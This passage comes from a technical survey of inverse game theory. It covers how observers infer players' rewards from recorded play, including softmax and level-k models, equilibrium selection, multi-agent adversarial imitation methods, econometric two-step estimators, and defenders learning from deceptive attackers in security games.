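| 20% | 13.3% / 9.3% | 68.5% / 33.0% | 200.1% / 40.9% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the rival methods were designed for small games. Wang and Klabjan had to rebuild both with neural networks and check only a random sample of the Bayesian method's 19.5 million constraints. The regulariser also favoured rewards that fall as the average distance between predators and prey grows. Average distance tends to rise and fall with the true measure, so this preference accounts for some of the correlation, but the rivals had the same regulariser. Early in training, when the reward still came mostly from the regulariser, the prey went to opposite corners and stayed there, but they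 had stopped doing this by the end.

The bigger limitation is that the players' mistakes were random deviations from near-equilibrium play. Random mistakes tend to average out over 320,000 recorded states, but a consistent misjudgement would not.

The objective can also be unaffected by mistakes when players need to randomise. In the number game, Row gets 2/3 on average whenever either player uses the equilibrium mixture. The difference is therefore zero under the true payments, however badly the recorded players choose. It is also zero under any other payments for which both players mix their picks at equilibrium, so the observer can't use the recorded frequencies to choose among them.

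*Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) compares the recorded players' actions with best responses. Its loss adds up what each player could gain by changing its own action while the others keep theirs. If the rewards are weighted sums of known features, the loss is convex in the weights. Computing it requires a best response for each player but no equilibrium, so it takes much less computation. In a simulated market where 20 firms chose how much to sell in seven places, the method stayed accurate with noisy observations, while a standard method based on equilibrium conditions produced degenerate estimates.

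This loss does respond to mistakes in the number game, but minimizing it doesn't always recover the true reward. Suppose the observer knows that mismatches pay nothing and that the payments for the two matches are non-negative and add up to 1. If Row mistakenly picks 1 half the time while Column correctly picks it a third of the time, the loss is smallest when a match on 1 pays twice as much as a match on 2, which is correct. If Column makes this mistake instead, the loss is smallest when both matches pay the same. The players' possible gains then add up to 1/12, compared with 1/9 under the true payments.

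### Estimating how reliable the players are

The softmax formula contains only the product β × Q, so careful players in a low-stakes game can produce the same record as careless players in a high-stakes game. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* nevertheless estimates β and the reward together for two softmax players in a zero-sum game.

The observer must supply C, the size of the reward weights (the square root of the sum of their squares). The method first applies the least-squares procedure of Liao and colleagues as if β were 1, which gives an estimate of β times the true weights. Dividing the size of this estimate by C gives β, and dividing the estimate by β gives the weights.

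In the number game with payments of 2 and 1 for the two matches and β = 1, least squares with exact frequencies gives 2 and 1. Their size, C, is √5, or about 2.24. An observer who knows C recovers β = 1, while one who sets C to 1 gets β ≈ 2.24 and payments of about 0.89 and 0.45. Both correctly find that one match pays twice as much as the other, but they get different values of β because they assume different sizes.

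The answer is unique if and only if the equations determine all the weights and at least one player departs from uniformly random play. The errors in the weights and the temperature (1/β) then shrink in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded rounds. This guarantee requires that players choose every action with at least some minimum probability.

In simulated games with ten actions for each player, five weights of overall size 1 and a true temperature of 2, the average error in the weights after 10,000 rounds was 0.124. The same least-squares method had an error of 0.140 when given the true temperature, 0.503 when given a temperature of 1, and 1.045 when given 4. The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Halving the temperature given to the method halves all the weights, which produces an error of about 0.5 when their overall size is 1, and doubling it produces an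 error of about 1. The rescaled weights still predict how the same players behave in the same game, but they would mislead an observer who wanted to predict how more careful players behave or compare the payments with a known sum of money.

A second test varied the assumed C from a tenth to ten times its true value. The relative sizes of the weights stayed accurate, but the estimated temperature was off by the same factor as C. In another test, the observer had only four of the five features, and the predicted play still became more accurate with more data. That test compared the inferred weights with the best approximation that four features allow, so it doesn't show that the weights correctly described what the players wanted.

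The method also extends to Markov games. In a simulated game with eight states, the errors fell at about the expected rate, even when the observer had to estimate the transition probabilities. But the simulation sampled every state equally often, and records of whole games rarely cover the states so evenly.

### Players who reason only a few steps

In a quantal response equilibrium, players make mistakes but know exactly how often their opponent makes them. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (Tian, Sun and Tomizuka, 2020) drops this assumption and allows players to be wrong about their opponent. In its model, a level-0 player follows a simple rule without strategic reasoning. A level-1 player assumes its opponent is level-0 and gives a softmax response, a level-2 player does the same for a level-1 opponent, and so on.

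Suppose level-0 players in the number game pick at random, and β = 1. A level-1 Row picks 1 about 62% of the time, and a level-1 Column about 38% of the time. A level-2 Row expects Column to pick 1 about 38% of the time and so picks 1 about 53% of the time.

Tian and colleagues add a distorted view of risk, taken from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological model of how people judge gambles. A player values a gain x as x^α and treats a probability p of the best outcome as

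w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

With c = 0.5, the value in their experiments, a 10% chance counts as about 20% and a 90% chance as about 59%.

Their observer looks for the reward weights and values of c that make the recorded moves most probable. It starts with all levels equally likely for each player and updates those probabilities after every move. If a player presses ahead where only a level-1 player would expect the opponent to yield, that player is probably at level 1.

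In the test, two agents had to leave a room through different doors without colliding. The level-0 rule was to give way to the other agent's intended move, and no agent was above level 2. From 100 simulated demonstrations, the method identified the two agents' levels with 86% and 92% accuracy. Its inferred rewards had correlations of 0.87 and 0.89 with the true ones, compared with 0.62 and 0.46 for a one-agent maximum-entropy method. That baseline ignored limited reasoning and distorted risk, and it assumed the opponent's path was known in advance, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each part of the new model contributed.

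The two kinds of error can also offset each other. Two level-1 agents without distorted risk perception often collided because each expected the other to yield. With distorted risk perception, each underestimated the chance that the other would yield, so they became more cautious and collided less. An observer who ignored the distortion could mistake this caution for deeper reasoning or a stronger dislike of collisions.

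### When the assumption about errors is false

Wang and Klabjan need to know only that the experts' losses are small under the true reward, not what form the errors take. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* requires both players to make softmax errors with the same β. Tian and colleagues allow the players to differ in level and in c, but their observer has to know the level-0 rule, the highest level, the value of α and the shape of the risk distortion. In their experiment, the demonstrators followed the exact model the observer assumed.

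Wrongly assuming that both players have the same β can distort the relative sizes of the rewards as well as their scale. Suppose that in the number game Row has β = 1 and Column, a better player, has β = 3. Row then picks 1 about 45% of the time, and Column about 26%. An observer who assumes a common β concludes that a match on 1 is worth about 2.4 times as much as a match on 2, when the true ratio is 2. Constraining the weights to a fixed size doesn't correct this error. The error is a risk with records that pool players of different strengths, as most chess databases do.

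The result is worse if both players are at level 1 and the observer assumes a quantal response equilibrium. Row picks 1 about 62% of the time and Column about 38%. With β = 1 and mismatches known to give zero reward, the only rewards that fit are 0.5 for a match on 1 and −0.5 for a match on 2. In that game Row prefers 1 whatever Column does, so the observer would not infer that Row wants to match. An observer with the correct model would learn from the same record only that the reward for a match on 1 is one point higher than for a match on 2. Adding games in which Row is known to be at level 2 would determine both rewards.

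An observer can assume less by only limiting how much either player could gain by deviating, as Barbara and colleagues do for approximate equilibria. But this limit can also be wrong. The level-1 Column could gain about 0.33 a round by always picking 2, so any smaller limit would exclude the true payments from the feasible set. A larger limit would include them, along with many false ones.

The observer could expose the false equilibrium assumption by letting Row see Column's pick before Row chooses. After seeing a 2, a Row with the inferred payments would pick 1 about 62% of the time, while a Row with the true payments would do so about 27% of the time. Similarly, watching Alice play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards would reveal whether she wants to beat him, if she tends to choose what she wants. More rounds between the same level-1 players wouldn't expose the assumption, because the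 inferred payments reproduce the frequencies of their picks exactly. A new Column wouldn't help either if Row still expected random picks.

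## What changes when the players' interests are not strictly opposed?

If the players' interests partly coincide, the observer must infer two reward functions instead of one, so the number game has eight unknown payments instead of four. The observer can then learn about Row's payments from Column's choices only by making an extra assumption.

A general-sum game can have several equilibria with different values, so it also matters to the observer which one the players follow. This matters little in a zero-sum game, because all its equilibria have the same value.

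Suppose Column stops paying Row, and both players now receive the amount in the original table: 2 each if both pick 1, 1 each if both pick 2, and nothing for a mismatch. This coordination game has three equilibria:

- Both always pick 1, and each gets 2.
- Both always pick 2, and each gets 1. Both would prefer to match on 1, but a player who switched alone would get nothing.
- Each picks 1 a third of the time, and each gets 2/3 on average.

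In the mixed equilibrium, Row and Column play the same policies as two minimax players did when Column wanted to avoid a match. So an observer who knows both policies completely still can't tell whether Row and Column are opponents or partners.

If both players always pick 2, the equilibrium conditions imply only that neither would gain by switching alone. They don't limit the payoff from a match on 1. An observer who assumed that players find the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would wrongly conclude that a match on 1 is worth no more than a match on 2. The players may have got into the habit of picking 2.

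Knowing the rewards isn't enough to predict which equilibrium the players will reach either. Lin, Adams and Beling point out in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-sum Stochastic Games* that this makes it unclear how to define the likelihood in a Bayesian method, because the same rewards are compatible with very different play.

Random mistakes remove this ambiguity only if they are frequent enough. With β = 1, the coordination game has a single quantal response equilibrium, in which each player picks 1 about 80% of the time. With β = 5, mistakes are rarer and the game has three equilibria. Each player picks 1 more than 99.9% of the time in the first, about 27% in the second and less than 1% in the third.

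### Early methods

The first methods for inferring several rewards avoided the choice between equilibria. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Natarajan, Kunapuli and colleagues, 2010) assumes that a central controller picks everyone's actions to maximise a weighted sum of the individual rewards, which turns the group into one agent.

Natarajan and colleagues tested their method on four traffic signals, each with 81 states describing how many cars were waiting. Together the signals have about 40 million states, so the researchers gave all signals equal weight and solved a separate linear program for each. The learned controller increasingly agreed with the hand-written expert rules until it had about 8,000 examples. After that it diverged from them, and the researchers attributed this to the controller finding better choices.

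Reddy, Gopikrishna and colleagues (2012), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for decentralized non-cooperative multiagent systems*, assumed instead that selfish agents play a Nash equilibrium and that the observer knows their policies. They showed that the observer can then infer each agent's reward separately, with almost the same program as for a single agent, because an agent's equilibrium conditions involve only its own reward once the other agents' policies are fixed.

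For each player, the program selects a reward under which the observed policy beats the best alternative action by a wide margin, with a penalty for many non-zero rewards. But in any state where a player randomizes between actions, the margin is zero under every reward that fits the observed policy. The game with the inferred rewards may also have other equilibria, so anyone who uses it to predict play still has to choose one.

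*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) predicts pairs of actions in one-shot games without assuming that the players choose independently. It builds on the correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal, such as a traffic light, selects a pair of actions and each player sees only its own action. Neither player can gain by choosing a different action. In the coordination game, a coin toss could send both players to 1 or both to 2, for an average payoff of 1.5 each.

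Waugh and colleagues allow the recorded players to be out of equilibrium. They measure regret, the most a player could have gained by following a rule such as "pick action 2 whenever the signal is to pick action 1". The predicted play must have no more regret than the recorded play. Since the observer doesn't know the true reward, this must hold for every reward that is a weighted sum of the known features. Many predictions usually qualify, and the method chooses the most random one, which has the smallest worst-case prediction error among them. The optimisation also produces weights that the observer can interpret as rewards.

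### Five assumptions about the equilibrium

Lin, Adams and Beling extended the inequalities of the zero-sum method to two rewards, r₁ and r₂, in games with many states. They assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities, both policies and the type of equilibrium that the players agreed on. They treat five types:

| Assumed play | Requirement | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | No other pair of actions gives the two players a higher total | Quadratic program |
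| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which neither player loses if the other deviates | Quadratic program |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which each player gets the most that any pair of actions offers it | Quadratic program |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The correlated equilibrium with the highest total | Linear program |
| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The Nash equilibrium with the highest total | Linear program |

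In the coordination game, the outcome where both players always pick 1 fits all five descriptions except the adversarial one. The mixed equilibrium is adversarial because each player's average reward stays at 2/3 whatever the other does. The outcome where both always pick 2 is a Nash equilibrium but fits none of the five, so an observer who assumed any of them would have to infer a false reward.

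The first three requirements become linear inequalities, with B, B_a, B_o and D defined as before. Write B_ao for the version of B in which the agent always takes action a and the opponent always takes o. The cooperative condition is

(B − B_ao)D(r₁ + r₂) ≥ 0 for every a and o

A Nash equilibrium requires

(B_a − B)Dr₁ ≤ 0 for every a, and (B_o − B)Dr₂ ≤ 0 for every o

An adversarial equilibrium must also satisfy

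(B_o − B)Dr₁ ≥ 0 for every o, and (B_a − B)Dr₂ ≥ 0 for every a

If r₂ = −r₁, the adversarial conditions are the same as the minimax conditions. A coordination equilibrium adds the cooperative condition, applied to r₁ and r₂ separately. In all three cases, the program picks the pair of rewards closest to two Gaussian priors, as the zero-sum method does with one reward and one prior.

Lin, Adams and Beling justify this approach by saying that these types of play are unique when they exist, but strictly, only their values are unique. For example, if a match on 2 also gave each player a payoff of 2, both ways of matching would be coordination equilibria.

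The two utilitarian types are harder to handle. Whether the observed equilibrium has the highest total depends on all the other equilibria, which the observer hasn't seen and which change with the candidate rewards. Lin, Adams and Beling therefore consider what the players could achieve by cooperating fully for one step and then returning to their observed policies. Let V(s) be the sum of both players' values, and let y(s) be an upper bound on the total from such a step. The linear program maximises

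the sum over s of [V(s) − λ(y(s) − V(s))], minus a penalty for non-zero rewards

subject to the equilibrium inequalities. The first term favours rewards that make the observed play valuable, and the second, weighted by λ, favours rewards that leave little to gain from cooperation. The rewards also need a size limit, because otherwise doubling them all would double the objective.

This objective is a reasonable guide, but it doesn't guarantee that the observed equilibrium has the highest total under the inferred rewards. It can also miss rewards that exist in the original game. Suppose both players always pick 2 in the one-shot coordination game, and the observer limits rewards to between −1 and 1. With a small penalty for non-zero rewards, the program gives each player 1 for a match on 2 and 0 for everything else, including the more valuable match on 1.

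### Exact recovery on a small grid

The main tests used two small grid games in which two players move at the same time and try to reach home. In the first game they have separate homes, and in the second they share one and face barriers that block some moves half the time. A player gets a reward of 1 for reaching home, which ends the game. In the coordination version, the players get this reward only if they arrive together. The researchers computed the policies with a learning algorithm designed for the assumed type of play.

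The table shows the error in the inferred rewards for the first game, with the rewards rescaled to between 0 and 1. The decentralised method is from Reddy and colleagues.

| Assumed play | Matching method | One-agent method | Decentralised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | 0.0015 | 0.061 | 0.104 |
| Coordination equilibrium | 0.026 | 0.409 | 0.085 |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | 0.0013 | 0.287 | 0.089 |
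| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0.271 | 0.104 |

The second game gave similar results. Equilibrium play alone doesn't determine a reward, as the results on ambiguity show, so reaching an error of zero required extra information from the researchers' assumptions. They correctly expected most rewards to be zero and the rest to depend mainly on getting home. They also told each method the correct type of equilibrium, and acknowledge that strong prior information and tuning helped. They didn't report what happens when the observer assumes the wrong type of equilibrium.

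One experiment tested the effect of incomplete policies by replacing the policies in some of the first grid game's 72 states with uniformly random play. The error of the utilitarian Nash method rose from 0 to 0.052 when policies were replaced in one state and to 0.116 when they were replaced in ten. At ten states, this method was less accurate than the decentralised method with complete policies.

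In the soccer test of the adversarial version, the players were playing a zero-sum game, but the observer didn't assume this. With either of the two better prior means and the structured covariance, the inferred rewards worked about as well in play as those from the zero-sum method. With the weak mean they did worse, and a player using them won between 44% and 47% of the decided games against a player using the zero-sum rewards. Knowing that interests are opposed is therefore useful when the observer knows little else.

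### Learning rewards and policies with neural networks

Neural methods replace these state-by-state programs with networks and learn from sampled play instead of complete policies and a known transition matrix. They still need the game or a simulator to try out the learned players' policies.

*Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) introduced MAGAIL, which extends a one-agent method called GAIL. Each player has a policy network and a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability D that a given state and action came from the expert records. Training repeats three steps:

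1. The current policies play against each other and generate new games.
2. Each discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the generated ones.
3. Each policy learns by reinforcement learning to choose actions that its discriminator takes for the expert's.

*DecompGAIL* (2025), which uses the same alternation to simulate traffic, defines the reward in the third step as −ln(1 − D). The reward is about 2.3 when D = 0.9 and about 0.1 when D = 0.1. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can't distinguish the two sources, so D is 0.5 and the reward is about 0.69 for every action. The final discriminator therefore contains no information about what the expert wanted.

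The derivation of MAGAIL starts from Nash equilibrium and assumes that each inferred reward has only one equilibrium, so it does not address the problem of equilibrium selection. In practice, the algorithm only trains the learned players to visit the same states and take the same actions as the experts, so it can copy whichever equilibrium the records contain.

The user can build in what they know about the players' interests. Players who share a reward can share a discriminator, while players whose interests are unknown get separate ones. A zero-sum version compares games in which an expert on one side plays against the learned policy on the other.

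Two of the four main tests were competitive. In predator-prey, three slow predators chase a faster prey, and in keep-away, an adversary tries to stop a player from reaching a target that only the player knows. The researchers tested each learned policy against an opponent trained by behaviour cloning. With separate discriminators, the prey scored −85.0, compared with −93.2 for a cloned prey, and the keep-away player scored 28.7, compared with 24.2 for a cloned player. Both did better than cloning against one fixed opponent. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) separately examines how exploitable policies learned by imitation are.

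### A reward that survives training

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents MA-AIRL, which changes the discriminator so that a reward remains after training. It also replaces Nash equilibrium with the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. In a one-shot game, this equilibrium is how often each combination of actions would occur in the long run if the players took turns revising their actions, each choosing a softmax response to the others' current actions.

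In the coordination game with β = 1, the players both pick 1 about 61% of the time, both pick 2 about 22% of the time, and fail to match otherwise. This distribution is unique and includes both ways of matching, so the observer doesn't have to choose between them. But it describes players who react to each other's actual picks. When they choose independently, as in the quantal response equilibrium with the same β, both pick 2 only about 4% of the time.

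This difference matters more when interests conflict. In the zero-sum number game, Row and Column would match about 79% of the time if Row always revised last, but only about 19% if Column did. Independent softmax players match about 49% of the time. The concept is therefore a doubtful description of opponents who move simultaneously. This problem disappears in a turn-based game, because only one player chooses at each step.

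For games with several steps, the definition works backwards from the last step and includes future rewards in each player's choice. The resulting joint distribution usually has no simple formula, so MA-AIRL maximises a pseudolikelihood, the product of the probabilities of each player's recorded action given what the others did. With enough data, this gives the same answer as maximising the full likelihood, provided the experts follow such an equilibrium.

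The discriminator for each player is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q(a | s))

where q is the player's current learned policy. The function f has two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here g is the estimated reward, and h is a potential meant to absorb any shaping. Training alternates between the discriminators and the policies as in MAGAIL, but each discriminator update changes g and h, and the policies can train on g. When the discriminator can't distinguish the two sources, exp(f) equals q, so f is the logarithm of the expert's probability for that action. An action with probability 0.8 has f = −0.22, and one with probability 0.2 has f = −1.61. So f still differs between actions after the policies have learned to imitate the experts.

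On its own, though, f is just the log-policy reward, which fits any behaviour. Whether g describes what the players want better than f does depends on whether training correctly separates g from h.

The tests used 200 recorded games of 50 steps each, played by experts trained on known rewards. Two tasks were cooperative, and only keep-away was competitive. The table gives the linear correlation between the inferred and true rewards, where 1 is perfect.

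| Task | MAGAIL | MA-AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation (three players) | 0.556 | 0.882 |
| Cooperative communication (two players) | 0.612 | 0.848 |
| Keep-away, player seeking the target | 0.497 | 0.720 |
| Keep-away, adversary | 0.392 | 0.667 |

MA-AIRL did better than MAGAIL throughout, but its correlations were lowest in the competitive game. Its policies also scored closer to the experts in the cooperative tasks. In navigation, the experts scored −43.2, MA-AIRL −47.5, MAGAIL −52.8 and random players −391.3.

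In keep-away, an expert player scored −6.80 against an expert adversary. Against the same adversary, the MA-AIRL player scored −6.79 and the MAGAIL player scored −6.98, a difference smaller than the reported spread of about 0.3. The MA-AIRL adversary held the expert player to −7.37, a better result than the expert adversary's. One competitive game is little evidence about others, and none of these tests resembled a long board game.

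More recent theory has mostly dealt with opposed interests. Liao and colleagues and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* both study zero-sum games, where the quantal response equilibrium is unique. Villin and Dimitrakakis's result about observing a player with two groups of partners is an exception because it also applies when interests overlap. Bergerault and colleagues relax the goal to finding a reward that leads to nearly the same best responses as the true one.

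### Letting the players solve the game

Economists face the same problem when they estimate firms' payoffs from market data. For example, an economist might observe firms' yearly decisions to enter or leave a market, along with the market's size and the number of competitors, and want to estimate the cost of entry and how much each competitor reduces profits.

Two-step methods use the fact that the firms have already solved the game, which avoids having to solve it again for each guess at their payoffs. The more obvious method is to guess the payoffs, solve the game and compare the solution with the data. The lecture slides *Estimating Dynamic Models Using Two Step Methods* (2024) call this generally infeasible, because each guess requires solving for the values of all firms in every state, and there may be several solutions.

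Bajari, Benkard and Levin (2007), in *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition*, assume a Markov perfect equilibrium, an equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate the firms' policies and the transition probabilities directly from the data. For example, find out how often a firm enters a market of a given size with two competitors.
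2. Simulate the market with these policies, then simulate it again with one firm's policy changed and its rivals' policies kept the same. Choose the payoffs under which such changes bring the firm as little gain as possible.

The second step samples alternative policies and penalises violations of the Nash inequalities instead of ruling out every reward that breaks one. If payoffs are weighted sums of known features, the economist can simulate once and reuse the feature totals for every candidate set of weights.

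This method doesn't need a rule for selecting an equilibrium. If all the data come from the same equilibrium, the first step estimates its policies, whether or not it is the best one for the firms. An observer who sees two players always pick 2 doesn't have to assume that 2 is the most valuable match. But the observer can't tell from the record what reward the players would get for matching on 1, and predicting play in a changed game still requires choosing an equilibrium.

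The assumption of a single equilibrium is essential. Suppose half of the markets in the data have settled on 1 and the other half on 2. In the pooled data, each player picks 1 half the time. If the observer knows that mismatches give zero reward, the second step assigns the same reward to both matches, although one actually gives twice as much as the other. The observer could detect the problem because the players match every time, while players choosing independently with these frequencies would match only half the time. With enough data from each market, the observer could estimate the policies separately for each one.

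Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, study games in which each firm also has private information about its own payoffs, such as a temporary rise in costs. Its choices look random to an outsider, and they follow the softmax formula under a common assumption about these private shocks. A surprising decision then reflects information the economist lacks, whereas in the softmax models of game players it is a mistake. Both interpretations can fit the same choice frequencies.

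Two-step estimates can be badly biased when data are scarce, because errors in the estimated policies carry over into the payoff estimates. Aguirregabiria and Mira therefore repeat the procedure. They use the estimated payoffs to compute each firm's response to the estimated policies, treat these responses as improved policy estimates, and estimate the payoffs again. This helps when the initial frequency estimates are very imprecise. They applied the method to the entry and exit of firms in Chilean retail markets.

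But repetition can also lead away from the equilibrium in the data. A comment by Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), also titled *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, gives an example in which the estimates may stay wrong however much data there is. The coordination game with β = 5 has the same problem. Suppose the players are at the equilibrium where each picks 1 about 27% of the time, and the observer's first estimate is 28%. Even with the correct payments, the softmax response to 28% is 31%, the response to 31% is 41%, and two more rounds take the estimate above 99%. An initial estimate of 25% would instead fall towards zero.

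## Does an inferred reward still serve against a new opponent?

Suppose a leader chooses between two rows, and a follower who knows how often the leader picks each row chooses between two actions, L and R. R always gives the follower a reward of 0. L gives one follower, Ana, a reward of 1 in row 1 and −1 in row 2. It gives another follower, Ben, a reward of −1 in row 1 and 1 in row 2.

If the leader picks each row half the time, L and R are both worth 0 on average to Ana and Ben. As softmax players, they each pick L half the time, so an observer can't tell them apart, however many rounds they play. But if the leader always plays row 1 and β = 1, Ana picks L with probability 0.73 and Ben with probability 0.27.

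An observer who has seen Ana play only against the mixing leader might infer that she has Ben's reward, which fits the record perfectly. That mistake lowers the earnings of a leader who gets 1 whenever the follower picks L. The best policy against Ana is to play row 1 every time, which earns 0.73 a round. A leader who mistakes her for Ben plays row 2 every time and earns 0.27, less than the 0.5 from keeping the equal mixture.

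### Judging a reward by the leader's loss

Bergerault and colleagues judge inferred rewards using Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds to it. The leader computes the best policy for the inferred reward and plays it against the real follower. Its loss is how much less it earns than it could have earned by knowing the true reward. This loss takes into account how the follower adapts to the leader's policy, whereas the Nash gap holds the other player's policy fixed. A reward is strategically identifiable if the data determine it well enough to make this loss small, so errors that never change the leader's choice of policy don't matter.

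To prove that one fixed pair of policies may not be enough for this, Bergerault and colleagues use a general version of Ana and Ben. Let the recorded leader pick row 1 with probability p. Suppose that for one follower, L beats R by 1 − p in row 1 and loses to it by p in row 2, and that the other follower's preferences are the exact reverse. Against the recorded leader, the average advantage of L is

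p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p = 0

so both followers pick L half the time. If a new leader picks row 1 with probability q, the advantage becomes q − p for one follower and p − q for the other, and any change that attracts one repels the other equally. With β = 1, no algorithm that learns only from the recorded pair can guarantee a loss of 0.077 or less with a probability above one half.

Which pair of followers looks identical depends on p. A leader who picked row 1 in 60% of rounds would see Ana choose L 55% of the time and Ben 45%, and could tell them apart, but some other pair would look identical. So the theorem shows that no single recorded policy works for every possible follower. One opponent can still be enough when known features leave few enough unknown weights to satisfy the rank condition.

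Researchers who model poachers and other attackers had similarly observed that accurate predictions of an adversary's behaviour aren't enough to find the defender's best strategy. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2015) gives a theoretical explanation for this observation.

### Choosing policies that reveal more

A leader who can experiment has an easy way to tell Ana from Ben: play row 1 for a while. After eleven rounds, checking whether the follower picked L more often than R gives the right answer about 95% of the time. In larger games it is less obvious what to try. *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) proposes choosing the leader's action with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how strongly the follower's choice probabilities react to small changes in the unknown reward. Bergerault and colleagues build on the same idea.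 They assume that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and their algorithm works as follows:

1. In a warm-up phase, play a mixture of leader actions chosen in advance to give some information about every weight that affects the follower's choices.
2. Find the weights that make the follower's recorded responses most probable under the softmax model.
3. Using these weights, find the leader policy whose response would add the most information where the data so far contain the least.
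4. Play that policy, record the response and return to step 2.

After many rounds of equal mixing against Ana, the leader knows that L's two payments add up to zero but knows nothing about the difference between them. In the third step, the leader would then pick one of the pure rows, because the responses to those rows depend most on the difference.

Even a leader who experiments needs time. Bergerault and colleagues prove a lower bound with a game in which L attracts the follower slightly in just one of d rows, and the leader, who wants L, has to find that row. For d ≥ 32 and K ≥ 4d rounds, every algorithm has an average loss of at least

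(R / 44) × √(d / K)

in the worst case, where R is the size of the leader's largest reward. The constant is small. With 32 weights and 12,800 rounds, the bound is only about 0.1% of R. What matters is the rate, since halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. The algorithm's own high-probability guarantee is of order d/√K, so it has the best possible dependence on K but is larger by a factor of √d.

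The main test simulated poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using recorded elephant movements. The simulation divides the park into a 5 × 5 grid with 23 accessible cells. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and poachers pick a cell knowing how often the rangers use each schedule. A patrol that fully covers a cell reduces that cell's value to the poachers by two-thirds.

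Bergerault and colleagues compared their algorithm with five others. Two of these also let the rangers interact with the poachers, one using a new random policy each round and the other using the same random policy throughout. The other three learned from poachers facing rangers who already played an equilibrium. One of the three used the least-squares method of Liao and colleagues on both players' choices, which gave it twice as many observations.

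On the training task, where the rangers' interests were exactly opposed to the poachers', the active algorithm did about as well as the best equilibrium-based method. Its advantage was clearer on ten other tasks, where the rangers cared more about some cells than others and had to plan new patrols from the reward they had already inferred. The researchers chose these ten from 500 random tasks to be as different from each other as possible, which favours a method that learns about every part of the reward.

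A second test shows how a sensible leader can fail to learn. Only one of the leader's many actions affects the follower, and all the others earn a safe 0.75. With β = 2, committing to the informative action earns about 0.88, but a leader who never tries it can't find this out. The active algorithm soon discovered this, while random policies took longer as the number of actions grew.

The theory requires a much longer warm-up than the experiments used. The required length grows exponentially with β times the size of the weights. Without constants and logarithms, the formula gives nearly 100,000 rounds for the poaching game, but the researchers used 50 or none and found little difference between the two. Their guarantees also cover only one-shot games, repeated with a follower who treats each round separately. The follower must know the leader's policy and give softmax responses with a β that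 the leader knows, as the simulated poachers did. Games with several states remain an open problem because the leader would also have to explore the states.

### A follower who hides its aim

In *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023), the leader chooses moves to which followers with different goals would react as differently as possible. This speeds up learning compared with random moves, but the method doesn't account for a follower who knows the leader is learning and may react deceptively.

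*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how much an attacker can gain by lying about its rewards. Suppose one guard protects two targets, A and B, and the defender loses 1 whenever an attack succeeds. The attacker gets 3 for A, 1 for B and nothing if the target is guarded. A defender who knows this guards A three-quarters of the time and B the rest. Both targets are then worth 3/4 to the attacker, who by convention breaks the tie in the defender's favour and attacks A, so the defender loses 1/4 on average. If the attacker instead answers every probe as though A were worth only 1, the defender guards each target half the time. The attacker still attacks A but now gets 3/2 on average, and the defender's loss doubles to 1/2. More probing can't expose the lie, because the attacker behaves exactly like an honest attacker with those preferences.

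In security games of this kind, an attacker's optimal lie leads the defender to a minimax policy, which the defender could have computed without learning anything. Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a rule for using the attacker's answers. Suppose the defender guards B 49% of the time instead of 50% whenever the answers imply an equal split. An attacker who keeps up the lie then has to attack B and earns about 0.5, less than the 0.75 from answering honestly.

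Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), study a zero-sum Markov game in which the attacker knows the reward and can conceal it. The defender knows only a list of possible rewards and how likely each one is, and has to learn the reward while defending.

In one example, a thief and a guard each choose between a museum and a gallery in two rounds. The thief values the museum's items at θ and the gallery's at 1 − θ, and gets half the value if the guard is in the same place. An old log shows θ = 1/3, but θ has since changed to 2/3. A guard who trusts the log waits at the gallery both times, and the thief takes 2/3 from the museum twice, for a total of 4/3. A guard without the log chooses at random in the first round, sees the thief go to the museum and waits there in the second. Against this guard, the thief gets 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 on average over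 the two rounds.

This second guard assumes that the thief's first move is not a bluff, and a thief who expects that can do better. Visiting the gallery first earns the thief only 1/4, but the guard then goes there while the thief takes 2/3 from the museum, for a total of 11/12. If the guard initially thinks that 1/3 and 2/3 are equally likely, the equilibrium total is 7/8. The thief gives up 1/8 by choosing the first target at random, so the guard learns nothing from that choice. The guard returns to the place where the thief last appeared with probability 7/8 rather than always, so that the thief gains nothing by bluffing. Even against a thief who bluffs this well, the guard loses far less than by relying on the old log.

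Solving the game in general means keeping track of what each move reveals. If b(θ) is the probability of each possible reward and the attacker takes action a in state s, Bayes' rule gives

b′(θ) = π(a | s, θ) × b(θ) / (the sum of π(a | s, θ′) × b(θ′) over all possible θ′)

Zhang and colleagues show that the value of the game satisfies a condition like Shapley's, with the pair (s, b) in place of the state. This condition is enough to compute the attacker's policy, under which the attacker weighs the immediate reward of a move against the disadvantage of revealing information about itself.

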